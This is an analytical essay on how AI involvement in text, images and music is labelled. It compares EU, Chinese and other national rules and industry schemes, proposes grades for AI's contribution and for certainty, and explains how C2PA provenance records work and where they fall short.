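A text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to reach them. If anyone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

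The exception depends on what people do with the text after AI has written it, and it sets no limit on AI's share of the work. A newspaper may publish an AI-written summary of an article without a label if its editor-in-chief has controlled the text. A website that posts AI-written articles about EU policy without deliberate review must label them.

There is a reasonable case for the exception, because a reader harmed by a false report needs someone who checked it and answers for it, and a label doesn't provide that. However, the exception also means that readers can't tell from a missing label how a European newspaper article was made. Readers in the surveys that Kusters and colleagues cite want that information, but a European newspaper whose editors check its articles and answer for them may lawfully disclose as little as the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues examined.

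The law makes no such exception for deepfakes. In the invented newspaper case, the opinion article needs no label if the opinion editor checks its facts and substance and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, whether the author's program corrected commas or rewrote every sentence. The photograph may need a label however carefully the editor looks at it. Its signed record shows that AI edited one area, but whether the law requires a label depends on what that area held before and after the edit. The duty to disclose would probably fall on the contributor, since the newspaper had no say in how the contributor used AI. The newspaper would still have to ask the contributor about the edit to label the photograph accurately.

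### How the EU code lost its grades and partly regained them

Companies can show that they comply with Article 50 by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. The first draft, from December 2025, would have committed signatories to a common two-grade scale. *Fully AI-generated* meant content that an AI system made without authentic human material, such as a picture generated from a prompt. *AI-assisted* meant mixed work in which AI affected the meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or something similar.

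The draft's examples of AI-assisted content included removing objects, replacing a face or voice, and rewriting or summarising a person's text. The examples also included edits that looked small but changed the context, such as removing background noise so that an interview seemed to take place somewhere else. The draft required disclosure for both grades, with an icon to show which one applied. The drafters also planned an interactive icon that would show viewers exactly what AI had generated or changed.

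The lower grade was so broad that it could cover both a beauty filter that made someone look younger and a recording that mixed a politician's real words with cloned ones. Viewers would have learned that some authentic material remained, but not whether the important part was authentic.

The second draft, in March 2026, dropped the scale. In *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the European Commission states that the taxonomy "has been completely removed" and that the deployers' section was restructured "to simplify and streamline the commitments". The chairs of the drafting groups, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), explain in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they made elements beyond the Act's obligations voluntary and left the scope of key definitions to the Commission's guidelines.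 They don't mention the taxonomy, but both reasons are consistent with removing it. Article 50 requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated *or* manipulated the content, and a duty to specify which would have gone further.

The newsletter aicentral, in *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, offered a less flattering explanation: the drafters had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the scheme. It compared a photographer who uses generative AI to remove a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who uses it to invent a picture of a politician. The new draft left deployers to decide for themselves when such uses required a label.

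That objection was sound in March, because the deleted examples had helped deployers recognise content that needed disclosure. The July guidelines added many new examples, so deployers now have official guidance on the photographer's case, though the answer still depends on whether the edit changes the picture's meaning. The guidelines help deployers decide whether to label content, but they did not restore the two-grade scale, which would also have given the audience some indication of how much AI contributed.

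In June 2026 Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, in which grades return as an option. A visual label must have the capital letters "AI" as its main element, in English unless national language law prevents it. Signatories are free to design their own label or use one of three free EU icons:

| Icon | Intended use |
|---|---|
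| "AI" with "generated" | Fully AI-generated deepfakes or text |
| "AI" with "modified" | Deepfakes or text that AI manipulated or partly modified |
| "AI" alone | Any of this content, with room for the deployer's own wording or an interactive layer |

The drafters included the two worded icons because people in user tests found explicit wording clearer. But the code only encourages signatories to add "generated" or "modified" and to explain what AI changed, such as a face. A signatory can comply by labeling everything just "AI", in which case its audience learns as little as Meta's users do from "AI info".

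The worded icons also fit some mixed work badly. "Modified" suggests that a person made something and AI then changed it. If AI drafts an article and a reporter rewrites half of it, the text is no longer fully AI-generated, but "modified" reverses the order of events. The basic icon with a short explanation would be more accurate. Where appropriate, Bontcheva and colleagues also let signatories label only the part of a text that AI generated or manipulated. This resembles the *extent* field in the Getty's cataloguing standard and tells readers more than a single word about the whole article.

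The final code similarly loosened the requirement for information inside files. The second draft asked providers to record in signed metadata "whether the content is AI-generated or whether it is AI-manipulated". The final code asks them to record whether it is "AI-generated or manipulated", which a provider could satisfy with one value for both. If many do, later publishers will find it harder to choose between the "generated" and "modified" icons from the file alone.

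The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed it as adequate, so signatories have a recognised way to show they comply. The Commission expects other companies to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. A task force will work on common ways to disclose the type of AI involvement, which may lead to a finer scale.

None of the EU labels has a certainty grade. The law assumes that whoever labels the content also used the AI and therefore knows what it did. That assumption fails for a newspaper that receives an article from outside, and for almost everything on a social media platform.

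### China's three levels of evidence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require AI services to put visible labels on many kinds of output and hidden labels in file metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it.

Unlike Article 50, the measures also place a labelling duty on the platforms that distribute content. A platform must check each file's metadata, and Article 6 ties the wording of its label to what it finds:

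| What the platform finds | What its label must tell the public |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identify the content as AI-generated or synthetic | The content *is* generated or synthetic |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the user | The content *may be* generated or synthetic |
| Neither of these, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI generation | The content is *suspected* of being generated or synthetic |

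Each label therefore shows both how certain the attribution is and roughly what evidence supports it. A reader who knows the rule can infer from "suspected" that the platform found no metadata and the user declared nothing, but other readers may see little difference between "suspected" and "may be".

The order of the levels is open to question. Users who say they made a video with AI are usually reliable, since few people gain from claiming this falsely, yet their declaration leads only to a "may be" label. Metadata lead to the firmest wording, although they are easily lost. If someone uploads an AI-generated video with its metadata intact, the platform must present it as generated. If a second person posts a screen recording of the same video and declares nothing, the platform can at most call it suspected. The labels differ because the surviving evidence differs, even though the video's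 origin is the same.

Platforms must also write their finding into the file's metadata, where the next platform could mistake an earlier suspicion for proof. The national standard that accompanies the measures reduces that risk by giving each of the three levels its own value, so the metadata can show how certain the finding was.

WeChat, Douyin and other large platforms announced labelling features when the measures took effect. The announcements show that the companies built the tools, but not how often a "suspected" label is right. Accuracy matters most at this lowest level, where a platform can wrongly label the work of someone who used no AI.

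The Chinese scale does not grade how much AI contributed. A photograph with one synthetic face gets the same label as an entirely synthetic picture if the metadata identify both as AI content. The optional EU icons distinguish these two pictures, but a labeller cannot use them to express doubt about either. Neither law provides a complete scheme for a labeller who needs to show both the extent of AI's contribution and doubt.

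### South Korea, India and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that AI generated the output. It requires a clearer notice for images, sound and video that people could mistake for reality. The Act does not require labels to grade how much AI contributed or how certain the attribution is.

India's rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, require a prominent label on realistic synthetic images, audio and video, but exempt routine editing done in good faith. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers. Chinese platforms collect some of the same kinds of evidence, but in India the label is the same whether the user declares the content synthetic or the platform detects it.

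California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires large AI providers to embed hidden information in their output, including the provider's name, the system and the time of creation or alteration. They must also offer users a visible label identifying the content as AI-generated, which users can choose not to apply. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will require large platforms to show users whether a file carries provenance data indicating that AI generated or substantially altered it, or that a camera captured it. Viewers would see this evidence without a grade and would have to judge how much it proves.

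## Choosing what the label states

The art terms mix four questions in one list: confidence ("attributed to"), division of labour ("workshop of"), influence ("manner of") and copying ("after"). A single list running from "human" through "AI-assisted" to "AI-generated" also mixes different questions.

### Keeping the questions apart

The dispute over "The Blue Fighter" shows what can go wrong when one grade has to express both how sure an editor is that AI wrote a text and how much of the text AI wrote. An editor who didn't know whether to believe the detector or the author's denial might settle on "AI-assisted" as a compromise. But that label would mean that a person and an AI wrote the story together, which neither the author nor his accusers had suggested.

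A label also needs a separate entry for copying. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the rules for authors who self-publish through Amazon, classify an AI translation as AI-generated content, so a novel that a person wrote and AI translated falls into the same class as a novel that AI invented. An art cataloguer would mark a copy with "after" and name the original. A label for a translation can likewise name the source work and its author, and grade only the translation.

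Influence raises a different problem. In 2023 the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style on sale under his name. Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, separates two harms in such cases. Buyers credit the artist with work he didn't make, and nobody credits him as the source of the style. The label "AI-generated" helps with the first harm, but it doesn't name the source of the style. "Manner of Hanuka" would name him as the source, but it wouldn't show whether a person or an AI made the picture.

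Geddes would have AI companies disclose what they trained their models on, rather than oblige people to credit every influence on their work. It is sensible not to require labels to credit every influence either, because a labeller can rarely trace which works shaped a particular output. Sometimes, though, the influence is known. Three days after the South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022, a French developer released a model trained on his portfolio, and a label on its pictures could state his influence as fact.

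Music services have also had to ask whether the named artist exists. In 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown drew many streams before its AI-generated photographs of imaginary musicians caused a debate. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, describes Spotify's response, an "AI Personas" label for artist profiles. Spotify discloses AI use in the songs separately, in their credits, which is useful because a real singer may use AI on every track, and an invented singer may be credited with a recording that people played.

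### How far the workshop comparison goes

Leigh, in *The algorithmic atelier*, argues for treating AI as a workshop, with the person who writes the prompt as the master and the model as the apprentice. Raphael had more than fifty assistants in Rome. He supplied the preparatory drawings and painted the faces and hands himself, while pupils painted drapery, clouds and buildings. Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, interviewed an artist who similarly said that Michelangelo relied on apprentices in the Sistine Chapel but still gets the credit.

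These examples show that someone can delegate work and still be the author. But Raphael's pupils followed his drawings, while someone who types one sentence into an image generator leaves most of the composition to the model, so "workshop of" would overstate that person's part. The Getty's *extent* field is a better basis for a label because it records who did which part without requiring a judgment about who deserves to be called the author.

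A master painter was also responsible for the work that left his workshop. When Rubens promised to retouch a pupil's *Last Judgement*, the buyer knew whom to hold responsible if he didn't. An AI model cannot take responsibility in that way, so a label that describes AI's part should also name the person or organisation responsible for the result.

The art terms grade how closely a work is connected to one valued artist, because buyers pay for the artist's name. Much AI-era content has no creator whose name matters in this way. Someone who watches a video of a bombed street wants to know whether the bombing happened, and someone who reads a medical leaflet wants to know who checked it. Neither can learn this from a scale of how much of the work a person did, and readers may take such a scale as a ranking of quality.

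"Circle of", "follower of" and "school of" don't transfer to AI models, because they depend on where and when the maker lived, or on contact with the artist. A model can imitate a painter who died four centuries ago as readily as a living one. Dating can still rule out a model, because models have release dates. A text published before a model existed cannot be that model's work, just as a painting on a panel from a tree felled after Rembrandt's death cannot be a Rembrandt.

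"After" survives best, because it requires only a known original and a later work that copies it.

### What existing schemes measure

Amazon KDP's labels depend on whether a person or an AI tool created the content. Authors have had to tell the company about AI-generated material since September 2023, as The Bookseller reported in *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. KDP currently counts any text, image or translation that an AI tool created as AI-generated, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author created the content and AI only edited or improved it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and does not ask the author to disclose it.

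Authors can apply this test easily, and tidying up an AI draft doesn't exempt them from declaring it. But very similar books can get different results. An author who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft must declare it, while an author who has AI rewrite their own draft can call the result "improved" and declare nothing. Only someone with the drafts could tell how each book was written.

The recording industry uses the same two terms differently from Amazon. *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) announces a voluntary scheme supported by IFPI, the international record companies' federation, and seven other organisations. "AI-Generated" applies if AI made all or most of a recording's creative elements. The Italian federation's copy of the announcement, FIMI's *Music community introduces new labeling program to distinguish Generative AI*, gives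 an AI lead vocal as one example. "AI-Assisted" means that people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but AI made some expressive elements. Amazon would call those elements "AI-generated" and uses "AI-assisted" only for help with human work. The music icons differ only in their letters, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* describes as a capital "AI" for generated and a lower-case "ai" for assisted.

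Music credits can be more precise because they already list people by role. DDEX, which sets the industry's data standards, added AI fields in version 4.3.1 of its release message. The current version, 4.3.2 of DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, still includes them. Record companies can use these fields to report AI's part in a recording and in each contribution to it. LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a distributor's guide to the format, lists three values: none, partly and all. A track can therefore credit a human producer and an AI vocalist.

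Some of that precision disappears when LabelGrid summarises the credits. It records both "minor AI assistance only" and substantial AI-generated portions as "partly". It also gives each release the highest value found in any track or in the artwork. Spotify keeps the roles apart but, in the trial version of its AI credits, accepts a credit only for a role that AI performed entirely. The same release can thus get quite different results:

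| Case | IFPI's label | LabelGrid's summary value | Spotify's optional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People perform a song whose words and music AI wrote | None, since the scheme excludes lyrics and composition | "All" for the track | AI lyricist |
| An AI voice sings a song that people wrote and played | "AI-Generated" | "Partly" for the track | AI vocalist |
| People made the whole album, but AI made its cover | None | "All" for the release | None, since credits cover only audio |

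Each of these results is correct under the scheme that produces it. But a listener who sees "all" on an album with an AI cover will misunderstand the label unless it also shows which part "all" describes. DDEX describes the current signal as "a very simple level" of information and is discussing how to extend it.

A blank field is just as ambiguous. Spotify's *AI Credits* page says that a missing credit doesn't mean a song is free of AI. Apple Music has the opposite rule for its optional tags, according to the specification quoted in EDM Dance Directory's *Apple Music’s new transparency tags aim to flag AI-generated content*: "If omitted, none is assumed." Under Apple's rule, a record company that forgets to fill in a tag ends up making a claim about how the music was made.

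Outside music, the most detailed schemes are questionnaires. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* introduces a toolkit with questions about how much people did relative to AI, what AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The answers become a short standard statement, modelled partly on Creative Commons licences. The question about review is valuable because it identifies who is responsible for the work. The toolkit relies on honest answers, and IBM had reason to worry about getting them because some of its own programmers were reluctant to tag code they had written with an AI assistant, and some feared embarrassment.

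Scholars use disclosures organised by activity. The University of Waterloo's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework*, which the librarian Kari Weaver developed in 2024, covers the stages of research and writing. Texas State University's *AI Declaration Statement* adapts it, giving each activity a grade, such as "Cyborg" for conceptualisation, and a description of what AI did. The description is more useful than the grade, since few readers will know what "Cyborg" means. The *AI Declaration Statement* in a textbook from KPU, a Canadian university, lists "AI (unknown)" for proofreading in some chapters, which tells readers more than leaving the line out.

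Certificates of human authorship mark only the work that people made, and they can help makers who face false suspicion. Leigh recounts that Queen printed "No Synthesisers" on album sleeves until 1980, while critics were mistaking Brian May's layered guitars for electronics. IBM's toolkit has a modern equivalent, "No AI", which makers issue themselves. A certificate from someone else is stronger only if the issuer checks drafts or other evidence. The issuer also has to decide whether using an AI spelling checker disqualifies a work. Readers can infer nothing from a missing certificate, because the maker may never have applied for one.

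Some grades now affect whether a recording is eligible for charts and awards. Australia's recording industry association, ARIA, can remove ineligible AI tracks from its charts and revoke a number-one award, DW reports. The principles behind the rule allow AI assistance if a recording remains substantially human-made. Artists can challenge an exclusion with evidence, so they have good reason to keep their session files.

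### Dividing the credit

Jovanovska and colleagues wanted to know how artists would react if a computer divided the ownership of a picture between them and AI. They devised a mock system called ArtSplit and showed it in three videos to three academic artists and two content creators. The researchers chose the percentages in advance as a provocation:

| What the artist does | Artist's share | AI's share |
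|---|---|---|
| Writes a prompt and refines the result | 45% | 55% |
| Writes a prompt, supplies earlier work and accepts the result | 55% | 45% |
| Writes a prompt, supplies earlier work and refines the result | 55% (35% before refining) | 45% (65% before refining) |

The content creators noticed that refining a picture gave the artist no more credit than accepting it, and called this unfair. In the last video, AI's share also falls by 20 points, although the only change is that the artist did more work. Shares that must add up to 100 percent can't measure either side's work independently.

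The academic artists doubted that any percentages could be fair. One asked what could justify counting a prompt as 20 percent of the work rather than 30. Another compared image generation to rolling dice, since the right picture may come on the first roll or the tenth, and said that a long run of failures doesn't mean the machine contributed more. A third rejected the idea that authorship can be divided into separate steps, because an artist's concept keeps changing until the work is finished.

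One content creator accepted the numbers by treating them as measures of contribution, not ownership. This distinction is good for labels because it lets them state what each side did without settling who owns the work. Most interviewees thought that whoever had the concept owned the work, but one objected that a factory owner could make the same claim over the workers.

Five people are too few to show how common these views are. Jovanovska and colleagues also report that the content creators interviewed had never considered whether artistic contribution could be measured, but seemed to believe it could after researchers showed them invented figures. A percentage on a public label could give the same false impression of accuracy.

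In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) studied how people judged pictures they had edited themselves. Twenty participants from one software company used an experimental image editor, Roop, which suggests changes and keeps a history for each region of the picture. Afterwards they circled the regions they credited to themselves, to AI or to both. They then saw a heat map of their recorded activity. Each chat message, preview, request for similar options, rejection and accepted edit added one point to a region's score. Regions a participant had selected with a brush automatically got the highest rating.

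Eleven participants distinguished between asking for a change and deciding how it would look. One said, "I wanted zombies. I didn't know what specific kind of zombies." Another, who had asked for cement and wreckage in the background, agreed that the map correctly showed where they had worked, but credited AI with how the cement looked. A more finely drawn map wouldn't separate the person's contribution from the AI's, because both are in the same pixels.

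Participants who did more didn't always take more credit either. One who repeatedly redirected the AI's suggestions for a street felt responsible for the result. Another went back and forth over a road, gave up, and credited the final version to AI. The history helped people remember. One participant had credited some buildings mostly to AI, but called them more collaborative after seeing the requests in the history. The history also reminded the participant with the road of a request, but they still credited the road to AI.

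The heat map's rules caused some of the disagreement, especially the automatic top rating for brush edits, and the researchers had introduced the colours as a guide to human and AI effort. Even so, the study gives good reason to separate the record of who did what from judgements about credit. An editing history can show that a person asked for zombies and AI drew them, but not how much credit each deserves. Sahni and colleagues recommend presenting that judgement as the creator's interpretation, with links to the relevant history.

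People may also favor humans when assigning credit. In an IBM Research survey, 155 of the company's workers generally gave a person more credit than AI for equivalent work. A declared share of "80 percent human" may therefore reflect this tendency as much as the actual division of work.

Counting the words or pixels AI changed doesn't require anyone's opinion, but it doesn't measure how much the changes matter. If AI adds a 60-word paragraph with a false accusation to a 1,200-word article, it has written about 5 percent of the text. If it instead smooths every sentence and leaves the argument alone, it may have changed nearly all of the text. Similarly, a new face might fill 2 percent of a news photograph and a new sky 40 percent, but the face is far more likely to mislead. The label "AI replaced the face" is shorter and much more useful than an explanation of either percentage.

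### A worked scheme

The following scheme is a new proposal, and nobody has yet tested how often two labellers using it would agree. It has a contribution grade, a certainty grade and an evidence basis. The labeller applies it separately to each text, picture, recording or translation, and to parts of an item that have clear boundaries.

The labeller first sorts AI's changes into *corrections* and *content changes*. Everything that isn't a correction is a content change:

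- In text, a correction fixes spelling, punctuation or grammar, or replaces a single word without altering what the sentence means.
- In a picture, a correction adjusts exposure or colour, or removes noise, dust or scratches. It doesn't add, remove, move or reshape a person, an object, lettering or part of the setting.
- In sound, a correction adjusts volume or removes hiss. It doesn't add, remove or alter words, voices, notes or recognisable background sounds.

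The contribution grade then depends on what AI produced and on whether people had a complete version first. A version is complete if it has no gaps for AI to fill.

| Contribution grade | Test |
|---|---|
| No AI content | AI neither produced nor changed anything in the published version. |
| AI-corrected | AI made corrections and no content changes. |
| AI-altered | People had a complete version before AI made its first content change. |
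| Jointly made | People and AI both supplied content, and people had no complete version before AI began. |
| AI-made | AI supplied all the content. People only gave instructions, chose among results, made cuts or made corrections. |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't rule out any of the five grades above. |

An AI sentence that a person rewrites counts as the work of both, so paraphrasing an AI draft doesn't make it "no AI content". Like Amazon's rule, this test depends on whether the person or the AI wrote first. But an AI draft that a person rewrote and a human draft that AI rewrote now get neighbouring grades, whereas Amazon requires a declaration only for the first.

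Instructions don't count as content because labellers can't agree on how much of a picture a prompt determined, though they can check whether a person's drawing survives in the published version. This will seem harsh to an artist who has spent a week refining prompts, but the artist can describe the idea and the effort in a separate note. An author who used AI only for ideas can also add a note about them, since the grade covers only what appears in the work.

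A labeller who can rule out some grades but not choose among the rest should give a range, such as "AI-corrected or AI-altered". The certainty grade then applies to the whole range:

| Certainty grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Established | Records made during the work cover it from the first version to publication, someone other than the maker has checked them, and no evidence contradicts them. |
| Supported | A signed record, a watermark or a set of drafts that someone has checked favours the grade, and the labeller can explain why any contrary evidence is weaker. |
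| Unconfirmed | Only the maker's word or a detector's result favours the grade. |
| Disputed | The evidence favours different grades, and the labeller has no good reason to prefer one. |

The one exception for declarations is "AI-made", which is enough on its own for "supported" because the maker has nothing further to admit and seldom gains from declaring it falsely.

The evidence basis lists each ground the labeller checked. Drafts and interviews are listed alongside the declaration they support. An "unknown" label needs no certainty grade, but it should distinguish "no evidence found" from "not checked", because only the first means somebody looked for evidence.

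In the invented newspaper case, the labels would change as the editor learned more:

| Item and evidence | Contribution grade | Certainty grade | Evidence basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a complete signed record of an AI edit, but no description of the edit | AI-corrected or AI-altered | Established | Signed record |
| Article that AI "polished", according to its author | AI-corrected or AI-altered | Unconfirmed | Declaration |
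| The same article, after the editor compares it with the author's draft and finds rewritten sentences | AI-altered | Supported | Declaration with drafts |

For "The Blue Fighter", the Caine Prize trustees' findings would justify the label "no AI content, supported", based on the author's declaration and drafts. The label should also mention the detector's contrary result, since the scheme requires a reason for giving that result less weight.

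Before using the scheme, an organisation should have two people independently label the same sample of items. If they often disagree about corrections to photographs, for instance, the definition needs more examples.

### The case for a two-way label

A simple two-way label has advantages. In their joint statement, the heads of IFPI and its American counterpart call their pair of music labels "immediately understandable" and easy to apply at scale. Scale matters because AI-generated tracks made up 44 percent of new music arriving at the streaming service Deezer in April 2026, according to IFPI's announcement. Each extra grade also adds a boundary for people to argue over and more appeals for someone to review.

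Extra grades can also encourage gaming. Jovanovska and colleagues point out that artists could raise their ArtSplit score by performing needless actions. All five artists said they wouldn't do this if they already had the picture they wanted, but they had nothing at stake. Someone who could lose a chart place might add a paragraph or guitar part of their own to change the label from "AI-made" to "jointly made". Amazon's rule prevents this because later edits never change the class.

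Grading the parts separately removes most of the benefit of adding a human-written paragraph, because that paragraph gets its own grade and the rest stays "AI-made". People can also game the boundary of a two-way label, and they have more incentive to do so because the whole label changes at that one point. Spotify has argued against forcing every song into "is AI" or "not AI" when artists use AI for some parts of a production and not others.

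A publisher can also derive a simple label from a detailed record, but not the reverse. It could keep all the grades on file and show the public an "AI" mark for anything graded "AI-altered" or higher. If it had stored only LabelGrid's "partly", it couldn't later tell whether AI had cleaned up a vocal or sung it. Items graded "unknown" would still need their own mark, since leaving them unmarked would present them as human work.

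Two labels are enough when the question has only two answers. Spotify took this view of its AI Personas label. According to Carman, the company accepts that artists use AI in many ways but thinks it can determine whether a profile represents an actual person.

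## Reading signed provenance records

In the scheme just proposed, the grade "established" requires records made at the same time as the work. The main open format for such records in pictures, video and sound is Content Credentials, a standard maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. AI providers can use it for the signed metadata called for in the EU code.

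### Making and checking a record

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), takes a photograph as its first example. A camera that supports the standard goes through four steps:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the fact that the camera created the file.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the file, a short code that comes out differently if the data change, and stores it as another assertion. This *hard binding* ties the record to one exact file.
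3. It lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the holder of the key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a *manifest* and puts the manifest inside the file.

If the photographer then opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own. The new manifest lists the original as an *ingredient*. An ingredient can be a *parent* (the file that someone opened and changed), a *component* (such as a second picture pasted in) or an *input* (such as a prompt for an AI model). A reader can follow these links to trace a picture back to the camera.

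A validator, the software that checks these records, starts with the newest manifest. It confirms that the signature matches the claim, that the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, and that the issuer had not revoked it. It then recalculates the hashes. The validator can compare only the newest manifest with the picture, because the file no longer contains earlier versions of the picture. For those versions, the editing program checks each ingredient when adding it and records the result (C2PA, 2025). A reader who has only the final file therefore relies on that program for part of the history.

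### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves whose key signed the claim and that nobody has changed the protected data since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA states that validation shows only that a record is well formed, untampered, from a trusted signer and attached to the right file.

The signer is usually a product rather than a person. C2PA's trust list covers issuers that certify hardware and software, so a camera's signature authenticates the device but doesn't show who took the photo. Some of the signed statements may not come from the signer. The format separates assertions that the signer created from those it only gathered, and an assertion can carry a note that a person typed it in. The time beside an edit is also an unverified claim supplied by the program, although an independent time-stamp can prove that a file and its record existed by a certain date.

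*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene itself is true. For example, a camera aimed at a screen showing an AI-generated picture will correctly record a digital capture.

A signer can also add a record to an old file and make statements about its origin, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). An archive can use this to sign its scans, but the record then contains the archive's opinion about the origin of a picture it didn't make. The reader has to decide how far to trust the archive on that.

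*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises even the claim that the file hasn't changed. The hash leaves out an "exclusion range", so changes there go unnoticed. Some exclusion is unavoidable because the record sits inside the file it describes. C2PA tells developers of video software never to exclude anything that affects what people see or hear, so the pixels should be safe, but a caption or date in the file's ordinary metadata may not be. A valid signature on the file is therefore no reason for an editor to trust that caption or date more.

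### Valid records that mislead

In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III could sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode let him combine a new frame with an existing image file, and the camera signed the result as its own capture. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. Before the revocation, a validator would have had no grounds to reject the file, because the signature was genuine and the file had not changed since signing.

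C2PA describes a simpler attack in an invented scenario. Alice films civil unrest and signs the video. Years later, Mallory strips out her record, signs the same video as his own and presents it as footage of recent events. His signature is valid, so a news producer discovers the fraud only because Alice had stored a copy of her record in a shared database, where a search for matching footage finds her earlier time-stamp.

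A record can mislead without any fraud. C2PA advises against replacing a file's record but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. If a respected newspaper does this to a picture edited with AI, a reader who checks the picture finds the newspaper's valid signature and no record of the AI edit. People can also read too much into an accurate record, as Meta did with its "Made with AI" label.

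### The codes for mixed work

Each action in a record can carry a *digital source type*, a code for the method used to make the media. IPTC, the press industry's standards body, defines these codes and deliberately leaves intent out of them, so it has no code for "deepfake".

Four codes matter most for work by people and AI. The table combines definitions from IPTC (2024) and C2PA's July 2026 developer guide, *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content*.

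| Code | Meaning | Clear example | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained AI model created the media | A picture from a text prompt | A picture that AI developed from a person's sketch. IPTC's definition allows it, but C2PA's excludes work that uses existing media as a main input. |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone used generative AI to add to, correct or enhance existing media | Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, extended by AI beyond its frame | A photograph from which a generative tool removed one speck of dust |
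| compositeSynthetic | A mix of elements, at least one of them from generative AI | A poster that combines photographs with an AI-generated background | A street photograph with an AI-generated car pasted in, which also fits the code above |
| humanEdits | People changed the media with non-generative tools | A retoucher darkens a sky with a brush | Automatic noise reduction that a person switched on, which has its own code, algorithmicallyEnhanced |

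These codes are coarser than the contribution grades. The removed speck and a replaced face both get compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. The code humanEdits covers both adjusting the contrast of an AI picture and repainting half of it. IPTC once had a separate code for minor human edits but has retired it.

The meaning of a code can also change. IPTC introduced compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia because compositeSynthetic was not specific enough for pictures that AI had filled in or extended. IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023) defined the new code as combining AI-generated media with other media. The current definition covers any correction or enhancement with a generative model. Someone who reads the code in an older file should check which definition applied when the software recorded it.

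### How a record describes mixed work

C2PA's guide includes sample records for four situations that a labeller will often meet.

When AI edits a photograph, the record begins with an "opened" action that names the original as the parent. A second action names the AI program and carries a source type. C2PA codes this second action in two ways. In one sample, AI enhances an existing file and the code is trainedAlgorithmicMedia. In another, AI removes a tree from a picture's background and the code is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, which fits IPTC's definition better. A platform that only searches files for trainedAlgorithmicMedia would label the enhanced file as wholly AI-made. To avoid this, software has to read the code together with its action and check whether the file has a parent.

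When a person edits an AI picture, the newest manifest contains "opened", followed by "edited" with the code humanEdits. Neither action shows that AI was involved. The reader has to follow the link to the parent, whose manifest should contain a "created" action with trainedAlgorithmicMedia. If the parent has lost its manifest and the editing program adds no source type, the AI picture can appear in the record as a file that a person edited.

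If an ingredient has no provenance record, the program that adds it can give it a source type if it knows the origin. C2PA's example is an AI-generated background whose type is "declared by the claim signer". The specification forbids the source type field for ingredients that have their own manifest, so a reader can tell a declared origin from one with a signed history. An evidence basis should show this kind of difference.

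**AI changes one region.** The record of the removed tree gives the position of a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, with a short description of what was there before. Software could outline the rectangle for viewers. A region can also be three paragraphs of a PDF, a vocal phrase in a song, or a speaker's face between two moments in a video. Regions are a machine-readable version of the Getty's *extent* field, and they are the most useful part of the standard for contribution grades. But they are optional, because some programs don't track them. If the region is missing, the reader can't assume that AI changed the whole picture, or only a little of it.

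In 2026 C2PA also added an *AI disclosure* assertion. It must include the type of model and can include the model's name and the level of human oversight. Google's code for the assertion lists three levels: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". Because "prompt_guided" describes how a person directed the model and "human_validated" describes whether a person checked the result, someone who writes a prompt and then checks the picture carefully has to choose between two correct levels.

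A record can include the prompt, reference images and settings as inputs. These would help a labeller see what the person supplied, such as whether a picture began with a sentence or a finished drawing. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data, so many creators will have good reason to leave them out.

### The newspaper photograph, line by line

Suppose a validator shows the opinion editor in the invented newspaper case these entries for the contributor's photograph:

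| Entry | What the editor learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera manifest: "created", digitalCapture | The camera recorded the picture as a capture from life | Whether someone staged the scene |
| Camera manifest: valid signature | A device with the camera maker's certificate signed the record | Who took the picture |
| Program manifest: "opened", with the camera file as parent | The edit started from this photograph | Nothing, if the program checked the parent correctly |
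| Program manifest: "edited", compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI changed something | Whether it was a correction or a content change |
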